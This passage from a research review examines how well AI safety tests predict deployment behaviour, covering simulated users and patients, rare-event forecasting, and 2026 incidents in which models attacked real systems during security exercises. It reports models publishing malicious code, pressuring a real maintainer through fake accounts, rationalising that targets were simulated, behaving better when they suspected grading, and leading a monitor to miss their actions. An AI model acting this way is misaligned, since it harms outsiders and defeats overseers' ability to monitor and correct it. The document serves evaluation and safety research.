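### A simulated user can predict worse than no user

Chang and colleagues then had GPT-4o play the user. The table shows how well three methods predicted which questions real people would get right with each model's help. The figures are correlations across questions the researchers had set aside for this test.

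| Method | People using GPT-4o | People using Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers alone, in its own words | .49 | .61 |
| Simulated user, instructions only | .41 | .39 |
| Simulated user, trained on real conversations | .63 | .65 |

The simulated user given only instructions made the test look more like real use but predicted less well than asking the model directly. It rarely reproduced human mistakes, so it greatly overestimated how often people would succeed. Training it on real conversations made its messages more like people's and its predictions more accurate. But for Llama, the trained simulator scored only slightly higher than the model alone (.65 against .61), and the training required the human data that simulation is supposed to replace.

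WildChat and simulated users leave out different parts of the process that produces the outcome. A WildChat prefix preserves what a real person typed, including the vague wording and omissions. The outcome is the model's next reply, so the person doesn't need to be there to read it. But WildChat doesn't reflect the current mix of subjects and tools, so it is probably a weaker substitute for real users in agent work.

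Simulated users can test current models on current tasks, but a language model, rather than a person, selects what to mention and interprets the reply. Many of the failures in the trials by Bean and Chang arose at these two steps. A language model with the whole case in its instructions tends to pass on every relevant fact and seldom misreads a clear answer.

### Simulated customers

Newer studies have found the same problem in customer service. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from airline and retail customers. Language models normally play the customers, but Zhou and colleagues had 451 people do so on all 165 tasks and compared the results with those of 31 simulators. The agent, GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

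The simulated customers were easier to serve. They gave their details up front and were less likely to accuse the agent when something went wrong. People's messages were short 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o's, and polite 15% of the time, compared with 49%.

Simulators that behaved more like people were only slightly better at predicting the agent's success with real users in a study by Zhou and colleagues. The study scored each simulator's resemblance to people on four aspects of behavior. It then measured each simulator's error, which is how far the agent's success rates with that simulator were from its success rates with people on tasks of similar difficulty. Among the 12 general-purpose simulators in the main results, average resemblance and error correlate at only about −.17. GPT-4o's style was among the least humanlike, but its error was the smallest, at 9.6 percentage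 points. By the same measure, two groups of people differed by 8.1 points. GPT-5.1 reacted to problems more like a person than any other simulator did, yet its error of 17.2 points was the largest of the 12.

Resemblance still matters somewhat, though. Including four small models trained specially to imitate people strengthens the correlation to about −.65, mostly because two of them do badly on both measures. A simulator that can't follow its instructions is unlikely to predict anything well. Among simulators that can, these figures show no clear benefit from more humanlike behavior, although 12 simulators are too few to rule one out.

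Zhou and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by telling one simulator, GPT-5-mini, to behave more like the people in their study. Some features of its behavior moved closer to people's, but its prediction error rose from 18 to 29 points. The trial covered only 50 tasks, and Zhou and colleagues don't conclude that better instructions can never work.

The human participants in the comparison were imperfect substitutes for real customers, since they were paid to play the role and had no flight of their own to rebook. The benchmark's scoring is also doubtful, because people judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successes. The gap between 63.6% and 77.8% is a difference in benchmark scores, which are a weak measure of whether customers got what they needed.

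Simulators can also be accurate on average but wrong about particular groups. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 retail tasks, chosen so that an agent's average success rate with simulated customers was 50%. With American participants, the rate was reasonably close, at 45.2%. But it was 50.6% for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A company relying on the simulation would have predicted the first group's success rate well but overestimated the second's by about 11 points.

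Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulation underestimated success on the hardest tasks. The agent failed these tasks in all five runs with simulated customers but completed them 30.8% of the time with people. Chance accounts for some of this gap. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row in about a third of cases, so tasks chosen because the agent failed all five runs will look easier when they are run again, with either simulated customers or people.

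Simulated users have done better in other settings. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tested them on math tutoring and on writing documents with an AI assistant. When the simulators received profiles of real users, including their background and writing style, their ratings of assistants had a rank correlation of about .7 with people's ratings. They were judging how good the help was, which may depend less on reproducing users' mistakes. Like the trained simulator in ChatBench, these simulators needed data from real people first.

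### Virtual patients and a real clinic

Many medical researchers still validate simulated patients by how real they seem. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, built 44 virtual patients for training clinicians in communication. People trying to tell the virtual patients' answers from real patients' answers identified the virtual ones less often than they would have by guessing. This is good evidence that individual answers seem authentic, which may be enough for training. But a virtual patient whose every answer sounds real can still mention a symptom that most real patients would have left out.

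However, *Multi-Stage Patient Role-Playing Framework for Realistic Clinical Interactions* (2026) reports that simulated patients tend to be polite, orderly and medically coherent, whereas real patients speak in fragments and vary widely in mood and personality.

*VeriSim* (2026) adds such communication problems to simulated patients. This lowered the accuracy of medical models by about 15 to 22 percentage points. BioMistral-7B, for instance, fell from 64.2% to 41.8%. Human raters gave the conversations 4.05 out of 5 for realism. The drop shows that these models are sensitive to how patients communicate, but only a comparison with real patients could show whether accuracy would fall as much with them.

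Newer models have the same sensitivity. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gave six of them written cases and asked how urgently each patient needed care. When the models could answer freely, they were right in 84.7% of cases that included objective data and 72.6% of those that listed only symptoms. With little information, their errors shifted toward underestimating urgency. No patients took part, but people describing their own illness at home usually have only symptoms to report.

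The study also disputes a widely cited figure, repeated in *CARE-Bench*, that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of clear emergencies. That figure pools 16 variants of each case. On the basic version, the product made this mistake in one of four cases, and four cases are too few to estimate a rate.

Google's medical system AMIE was tested first with trained actors and then with real patients. In the studies with actors, it diagnosed as well as primary care doctors and was better than them in some respects. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic described their problem to a version built on Gemini 2.5 before an appointment. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final one in 90% of cases. Raters who didn't know which plans came from AMIE found no significant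 difference between AMIE and the doctors in the overall quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the treatment plans, but the doctors' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

The tests with actors therefore predicted roughly how AMIE would compare with doctors on diagnosis. This fits the pattern in the other studies, since real patients supplied the history and the outcome measured was AMIE's own output. AMIE also questions patients in a planned sequence and checks its summary with them, which should recover some of what they leave out. The comparison is imperfect because the doctors could read AMIE's conversation before seeing the patient.

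The conditions were also easier than ordinary use. A physician watched every conversation, and patients had to speak English as their main language and use a computer rather than a phone. All had already booked an appointment, and clinic staff had determined that none needed emergency care. The patients therefore didn't have to decide how urgently to seek care, a decision that Bean's participants got wrong more than half the time.

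## Security incidents in which models took real systems for simulations

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed cases in which models reached real computers and real people during cybersecurity tests, and some of the models treated what they found as part of a simulation. Testers who build mock offices or simulated patients worry about the opposite problem, that a model will notice the imitation.

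### Real targets inside an exercise

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organization's machines and retrieve hidden data. Anthropic assessed four incidents involving Claude models. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a real company's database.

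AISI had deliberately given its models internet access. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one exercise. In ten of them, models took unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 19 in all. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. Both organizations had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, so the incidents don't show what would happen in an ordinary product.

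The outside systems looked completely realistic because they were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent decided that the code-sharing site GitHub was "genuinely real", but the agent still appears to have concluded that the developers it found there were part of the exercise and not real people.

Mythos 5 sometimes argued that the maintainer must be staged because responsible organizers would never direct it at strangers, but the maintainer was real. The participants in Orne and Evans's acid experiment had trusted the researchers in much the same way, and their trust was justified.

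Believing that a target is real doesn't guarantee good behavior either. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When Anthropic replayed this run with a record showing that the company had existed for years, the model acted against it about as often as before (67% of replays, versus 69%). The model's belief about permission mattered more, since a notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23% and an explicit prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

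### The same evidence in and out of context

Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that description and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

Anthropic tested how Mythos 5 had interpreted evidence during the incident by showing each result the model had received from its tools, by itself, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. In the original run, the model clearly identified such a sign in only about 1% of its steps. It described the results as part of the simulation in 72% of steps and did not address whether the system was real in 27%.

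The fresh copies lacked the context of the original run, so this gap does not prove bias. A model told that it has no internet access can reasonably take a real-looking web page for a good imitation. But this becomes less reasonable as evidence accumulates, and Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions. Suppose the model is 99% sure at the start that everything is simulated, and each result is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent results would then be enough to make the real internet the likelier explanation, since 2⁷ is 128 and the starting odds were 99 to 1.

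The results are not fully independent, because one assumption could explain them all. An internal research model, also involved in Anthropic's incidents, tested its surroundings at length and decided it was inside a complete replica of the internet. That theory fits almost any observation, but such a replica is very unlikely to exist in the first place.

Anthropic also ran replays in which it changed the evidence and let Mythos 5 continue. Showing the model signs of a real system when it was about to commit to its plan increased the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. The model abandoned its original route only when a line stated outright that the target was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

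### Sixteen clarifications and a prohibition

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on their own institute's incident. During a long task, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary and works from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and replaced words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. From each version, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with another model simulating the tool results, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

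With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its behavior didn't change. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

The prohibition therefore worked in 22 of 25 runs, whereas 16 facts about the victim had no visible effect. Three failures is still a high rate for such a plain instruction, although with so few runs the true rate could be from about 3% to 31%. The edited summary also contradicted itself, because it still contained the attack plan. Järviniemi and colleagues note that an instruction about scope would usually come from the operator or user, whose instructions a model might give more weight.

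In Anthropic's experiment, one plain statement was enough to stop the original plan. Timing may explain the difference. Anthropic intervened as Mythos 5 was settling on a plan, while the institute intervened after the model had created accounts and contacted the maintainer. Anthropic found a similar effect when it reminded the model which systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder.

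Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. Of the seven in the institute's main comparison, six often continued the attack in circumstances where they answered that it would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued it. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

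All these models were continuing an attack that Mythos 5 had begun, which is easier than starting one. The institute needed new scenarios to see whether models would start such attacks themselves.

### One hundred new scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues used an internal version of the audit tool Petri to stage 100 security exercises. Each exercise had a stated target and began with a summary of failed attempts. The researchers counted how often a model then tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic had built its own replication, in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. It counted any severely harmful action, including faking an identity. The table shows both results and the main reason each model gave in the institute's runs for not completing an attack.

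| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code (institute) | Main reason for not doing so | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | Not reported |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | Not reported |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | 31% |
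| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles | Not reported |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful | Not reported |

In both tests, Mythos 5 misbehaved far more often than the other Claude models, but the tests gave different results for its successors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never reached the final stage in the institute's scenarios, yet they did something severely harmful in about a third of Anthropic's runs. Anthropic's measure is broader and its task had no permitted solution, which probably explains much of the gap. Anthropic warns that its auditor tries to draw out misbehavior, and that nobody knows how often such conditions arise in deployment.

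The two zeros also have different explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because it expected an attack to fail, so it might do worse where attacking is easier, while Opus 5.5 mostly objected to the attack itself. The 8% for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs it ran out of context (the amount of text it can process at once) before the exercise ended.

The institute also searched the models' reasoning for signs that they had recognized the scenarios as staged. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, although it identified one 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The newer Claude models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement after Mythos 5 comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. They note that all their scenarios are security exercises,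 so the results may not extend to other work, and that the results depend heavily on what models write about themselves.

### Mistake, motive or training

The simplest explanation is that the models made an honest mistake. They began in simulated environments, and in Anthropic's incidents the prompt had given them false information. Anthropic also notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may have taught models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. The research model's behavior fits this explanation fairly well, since it tested its surroundings and stopped when it recognized a real company's name. But its stopping may have been luck, because it did so in only 5.5% of replays from the same point.

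Honest error better explains why Mythos 5 started than why it continued. A mistaken model should change course when it learns the truth, but Mythos 5 often continued after clarifications that were enough to change its answers.

Both organizations suspect that the model reasoned toward the conclusion that let it finish its task, which the institute calls motivated reasoning and Anthropic calls biased reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues compiled 15 kinds of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and all of them favored a simulation. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because his project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. It made these arguments more often as the attack went on, although a grading model found that in 18 of 25 runs the new evidence suggested he was real.

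One-sided errors could also come from a fixed assumption rather than a motive, since a model that is sure it is in a simulation will interpret all evidence to fit. Anthropic has some evidence of a motive. When Mythos 5 conceded a chance of real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. It was also about twice as likely to concede possible harm when told that operators would not read its answer (27% against 13%). Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts in the model's internal activity, but the results only weakly supported a motive.

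Pressure to finish the task also seems to matter. When Anthropic explicitly gave the research model a way to end an impossible task without penalty, the model quit soon after its target went offline in every replay. This suggests that the model is inclined to stop rather than search for a new target, but Anthropic had also told it that stopping was acceptable, which the original prompt did not say.

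The third explanation is that safety training may have taught the models to give good answers about harm without teaching them to act on those answers many hours into a difficult task. The fading reminders and the gap between answers and actions both fit this explanation. However, asking a model directly about harm also makes it consider something it might otherwise never think about. In the replications of the incident, models reasoned explicitly about harm in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which they attacked, depending on the model. In many of the other attack runs, the models may have had the relevant knowledge without using it.

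The second and third explanations are compatible, because poor training could produce motivated reasoning. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5's final training omitted some early exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task can't be done. A version trained with more exercises of this kind averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake.

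XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organizations disagree about whether training or evaluation awareness explains why later models did better. Anthropic's comparison is the best evidence for training, because both versions came from the same partly trained model. But the scores come from simulated audits, so the extra exercises might also have made the model better at recognizing such audits. The institute had no access to the training process and could not test either explanation directly.

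### Good and bad behavior under suspicion

Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat misbehavior as important evidence of a fault even when the model has written that it is in a simulation. A model that does harm whenever it believes nothing is real will sometimes be wrong about that. Mythos 5 wrote that it was in a simulation while acting against real people, and OpenAI found similar suspicions in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real.

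A model's stated suspicion that it is in a simulation may also be an excuse. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) found that Astra spotted some real flaws in the simulation but invented others. It once dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had counted 63 characters. It also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. The attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not they could hurt anyone.

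Good behavior deserves less weight when a model is suspicious, because the effect of suspicion depends on what the model suspects. A model that thinks its surroundings are fake has less reason to hold back, like the participants in Milgram's experiments who doubted the shocks were real. But if it thinks someone is grading its conduct, it has more reason to behave well, which may be why Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less often when it called the scenario a test. Such good behavior may end when the model no longer expects to be graded.

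The second reason is arithmetic. For any kind of situation, the misbehavior rate in deployment is *s* × *m*₁ + (1 − *s*) × *m*₂, where *s* is the share of cases in which the model suspects a simulation or test, *m*₁ is its misbehavior rate in those cases and *m*₂ is its rate in the rest. If the model always suspects a test, that test measures only *m*₁. Suppose the model misbehaves in 30% of runs of such a test and *s* is 0.76%. Its misbehavior rate in deployment is then at least 0.23%, however well it behaves in the other cases. If it never misbehaves in the test, *m*₁ is zero, but *m*₂, which applies to 99.24% of cases, is still unknown.

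A bad result therefore sets a minimum for the deployment rate, but a good result barely limits how high that rate could be. The minimum can be far below the test score, in this example by a factor of about 130, and it holds only if a mistaken suspicion affects the model as much as a correct one. The incidents make this plausible, but nobody has measured it. *s* could also be much higher than 0.76% in work that resembles a security exercise.

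The institute's treatment of GPT-6 Astra shows a limit of its advice. In the 100 scenarios, Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Järviniemi and colleagues kept Astra in that evaluation, which mainly tested whether a model would break the rules, but excluded it from their main analysis of the replayed incident. That analysis was about how a model acts once it has learned that a person is real, and the result means little for a model that believes everything it reads is made up.

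Astra attacked more often than its predecessors, but Souly and colleagues don't claim that its alignment is worse, because it also voiced more suspicion. They did show that its suspicion didn't make it ignore all limits. In the ten scenarios that had most often led it to misbehave, Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. After the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49.

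A model's false belief that it is in a simulation can also distort the deployment figures that testers would use to check their forecasts. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring models, which reads transcripts for dangerous behavior, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages and actions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

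## Behaviors too rare or too new to check against deployment

Testers can check a forecast only if the behavior occurs often enough after release to be counted and someone notices it. The most serious misbehaviors are the least likely to meet these conditions. Developers work hardest to remove them, so the ones that remain tend to be rare. A model that sabotages its developer's work also has a reason to hide it.

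### How many conversations a check needs

If a behavior has the same probability *p* in every conversation, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ 1 − *e*^(−*np*)

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of showing the failure even once, and a 95% chance requires about 30 million. Measuring the rate takes more, since even ten expected cases would need 100 million conversations, and a grader's false alarms could far outnumber those cases. OpenAI designed its search for new types of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's traffic to catch those nearly 300 times as common as this failure.

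The same arithmetic gives the rule of three. If *n* conversations contain no cases, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from zero to about 3/*n*. Finding no cases in 1 million conversations is compatible with a rate of 3 per million, which would produce 3,000 failures in a billion conversations, compared with 100 at Williams and colleagues' rate.

Drug regulators use this rule for side effects that no one observed in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety methods, notes that the rule can make such a side effect look more common than it is. This happens when people read 3/*n* as an estimate, although it is only an upper limit, and one that is always high for a small trial, however safe the drug is.

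### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have tried to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in a test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from the fact that a model's replies are partly random, so a prompt that gets a refusal on one try might still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability and use it to measure how close a prompt comes to causing a failure, even if it never causes one in the test.

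They convert each elicitation probability *p* to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*. Statistical theory suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern:

log(1/*n*) = *aψₙ* + *b*

Here *ψₙ* is the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in a small test, then use the line to predict the highest score among many more prompts. In practice, −log *p* for the riskiest prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose it falls from 12 to 9 (in natural logarithms) between 100 and 1,000 prompts. The line then gives about 6.8 for 10,000 prompts and 5.1 for 100,000, so the riskiest prompt's chance of causing a failure would rise from about 0.0006% among 100 prompts to about 0.6% among 100,000.

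Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used a model to generate 100,000 requests for each substance. From samples of 100 to 1,000, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. To reduce computation, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence instead of sampling full replies.

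The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk, which is more dangerous than overestimating it, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

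In a smaller test with full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku, forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5. But the average gap between forecast and true probability was 17 percentage points, which is possible only if many of the probabilities were large, so this test is weak evidence about very rare failures.

The method assumes that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. In the experiments this was true by design, because "deployment" meant a larger batch of prompts from the same generator. Jones and colleagues did not compare a forecast with real traffic, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model and that users may find new uses for it. The experiments therefore test whether the line can be extended by up to three orders of magnitude, but not whether the test prompts represent real traffic.

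### Sampling from a model made unsafe

For a single prompt, there is a more direct way to estimate a small probability. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies much more often. They sample from this unsafe version and correct for the alteration with a standard technique, importance sampling:

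*estimated risk* = (1/*k*) × Σ [*p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*)

The sum runs over *k* sampled replies. For each reply *x*, *p*(*x*) is its probability under the original model, *q*(*x*) is its probability under the unsafe one, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if a judge considers it harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the original model's replies is harmful, compared with 1 in 10 of the unsafe model's. About 50 of 500 replies sampled from the unsafe model will then be harmful. If each counts as a thousandth of a harmful reply, the estimate is 0.05 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would have only a 5% chance of including any harmful ones.

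Angell and colleagues tried this on five small open models with 313 harmful requests, and compared the results with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request. The two generally agreed, and importance sampling needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. In the ordinary samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries.

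The comparison cannot validate the smallest estimates, some of which are far below one in a million. By the rule of three, if 10,000 samples contain no harmful reply, the true probability could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, and Angell and colleagues left requests with no sampled harmful replies out of the comparison. The method's estimates could also be too low without anyone noticing if the original model gives a kind of harmful reply that the unsafe version almost never produces.

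Even a perfect estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to deployment, because rewording a request can greatly change the risk. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the model Phi-4 had an estimated risk of about 1 in a million. For the riskiest of 25 innocent rewordings, the risk was 19%. Averaged over all 26 versions, the risk is at least 0.7%, several thousand times the figure for the original wording. To estimate the rate in deployment, a tester therefore needs to know how people phrase the request and how many people make it.

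Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst risk among unseen prompts, with good results, but those prompts were a random 70% of the same set of rewordings, so this did not test the forecasts against real deployment either. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers lack for most leading models. The experiments covered only single replies from models that don't reason before answering.

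### When only the models that pass are released

Developers also check their tests on an unrepresentative set of models. They retrain or withhold models that do badly on the tests, so most of their deployment data comes from models that did well. Psychologists call this problem range restriction, and employers have it too, because they see job performance only for the applicants they hired.

Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, recount a Second World War study in which the US military avoided range restriction by admitting 1,036 men to pilot training whatever their aptitude test scores. Every test predicted success in the whole group. Among the men who would have met the standards in force at the end of the war, some correlations were no longer significant, and one test appeared to predict failure.

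Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the usual correction for selection on the test score itself:

*ρ* = (*S*/*s*) × *r* ÷ √(1 + *r*² × (*S*²/*s*² − 1))

Here *r* is the correlation among those selected and *ρ* the correlation among all candidates. *S* and *s* are the standard deviations of the test scores in the two groups. To see how much selection hides, we can solve the formula for *r*, with *u* = *s*/*S*:

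*r* = *uρ* ÷ √(1 − *ρ*² + *u*²*ρ*²)

If the true correlation is 0.6 and selection halves the spread of scores, *r* is 0.3 ÷ √0.73, or about 0.35. A test that explains 36% of the variation among all candidates then seems to explain only 12%. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an entrance examination by how well it ranks the people admitted.

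The correction assumes the relation is a straight line and that outcomes scatter equally around it at every score. It usually helps even when these assumptions don't quite hold. Carretta and Ree cite a study of 147,288 scores from US Navy enlistment tests in which corrected correlations were always closer to the truth than uncorrected ones, though they were less accurate when selection was extreme.

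The correction would be harder to defend for AI models, because a rejected applicant stays the same but a developer can retrain a rejected model.

Retraining on scenarios like those in the test may improve the score without changing behavior in deployment, as the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test suggests. In that case, the released models no longer lie on the line that the formula assumes. If every released model scores zero, *s* is also zero, so there is no correlation to correct.

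The outcome may also be a yes or no, such as whether a model caused a serious incident. Pfaffel and colleagues point out that an organization then doesn't know the base rate, the share of all candidates who would have succeeded if accepted. They fill in the missing outcomes many times, using a statistical model fitted to the selected candidates, and average the results. This was more accurate than the formula above in their simulations, but it needs far more cases than the few models a developer releases. A weak correlation among released models could therefore come from a good test or a useless one. Developers could learn more from models that their staff used before the company decided to withhold them.

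### New uses and unnoticed failures

Williams and colleagues suggest that deployment simulation could estimate rare risks by oversampling dangerous conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards. This works only for situations that appear in the old conversations. If a new model is the first that can make payments from a user's bank account, the old conversations contain no such tasks to oversample. Williams and colleagues give the same warning about new tools in general.

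Testers can write scenarios for a new tool, but they have to guess what people will do with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that testing before release cannot anticipate every failure. It cites a study in which models trained to sound warm made 10 to 30 percentage points more errors, such as endorsing conspiracy theories, yet scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. The report infers that some harms appear only in deployment. But researchers found these errors by testing, so the example better supports the narrower conclusion that the usual benchmarks miss them.

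Even after release, the deployment data used to check a test may be wrong. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a trial with no reported side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and how long they followed the patients. Both questions apply to AI. A flaw that a coding agent hides in a program may cause no visible trouble for a year. And if monitoring detects only a share *d* of cases, the upper limit on the rate after *n* conversations with no detected cases is about 3/(*nd*), not 3/*n*. If *d* is 10%, a million conversations with no detected cases are compatible with a rate of up to about 30 cases per million.

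Poor detection can also make the worse of two tests look better. Suppose a model deceives users in 40 conversations per million, and monitoring catches four of them. A test that forecast 40 seems wrong by a factor of ten, while one that forecast four seems perfect. The second test is especially likely to match the monitoring if both use the same grader, since they will miss the same cases. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends on models revealing their intentions in their reasoning, which future models may stop doing. A developer can estimate *d* by planting examples of misbehavior in the monitored traffic, but only for kinds of misbehavior it already knows how to imitate.

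### Indirect evidence for an unchecked forecast

When a behavior is too rare to count, testers can check milder behaviors that lead up to it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses a mathematical version of this idea, splitting an event with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion into stages, each fairly likely given the one before, and multiplying their probabilities. The paper's experiments only predict when very small models will produce a particular word or word fragment, but the same reasoning applies to agents. Suppose an agent bypasses a security block in one task in 1,000, harms an outsider in 1% of those cases, and conceals the harm in 1% of those. The full sequence occurs once in 10 million tasks. A million deployed tasks would contain about 1,000 bypassed blocks and ten cases of harm, but probably no concealed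 harm.

Deployment data can thus confirm a forecast for the first stage and roughly check one for the second. To trust the forecast for the last stage, a tester has to assume that a test that is accurate for milder behavior is also accurate for severe behavior. But a test can be accurate for one behavior and wrong about a closely related one. OpenAI's simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rate of lying about tools to within 5%, but its forecast for calculator hacking, which is also a deception about a tool, was off by a factor of 21. Severe behaviors may differ even more from milder ones, because safety training targets them directly.

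Experiments that vary a suspected cause can help forecast what would make a behavior more or less common. If removing a threat or adding a prohibition changes what a model does in several dissimilar scenarios, the same change will probably affect the model in deployment too, although the effect of the change is more likely to carry over than the rate of the behavior. The inference fails if the change also makes the scenario look more or less like a test, or if the effect depends on something the experimenters held constant, such as how far the model has already gone in carrying out the behavior. That may be why clarifying the facts stopped Mythos 5's original attack plan in one experiment but not in another.

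These experiments also show which features of deployment a scenario should reproduce. Matching how strictly real operators set limits, and how long ago the model read them, makes a mock office more informative than adding convincing company logos does. But researchers can match only the features they have thought to vary, and few people would have guessed that an innocent rewording could raise a risk from 1 in a million to 19%.

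Evidence that a model took a scenario as real makes it less likely that the model behaved well only for a grader, but it doesn't show that the scenario was the right one. The nurses in both hospital studies had no reason to suspect an experiment, yet nearly all obeyed in one and few did in the other. A low average rate of suspicion can also mislead, because the runs that offer a chance to do serious harm are usually the ones that look most like tests. A model could miss the test in 99.9% of runs and still recognize it in every run where it could do serious harm. Testers should therefore measure suspicion separately in those runs.
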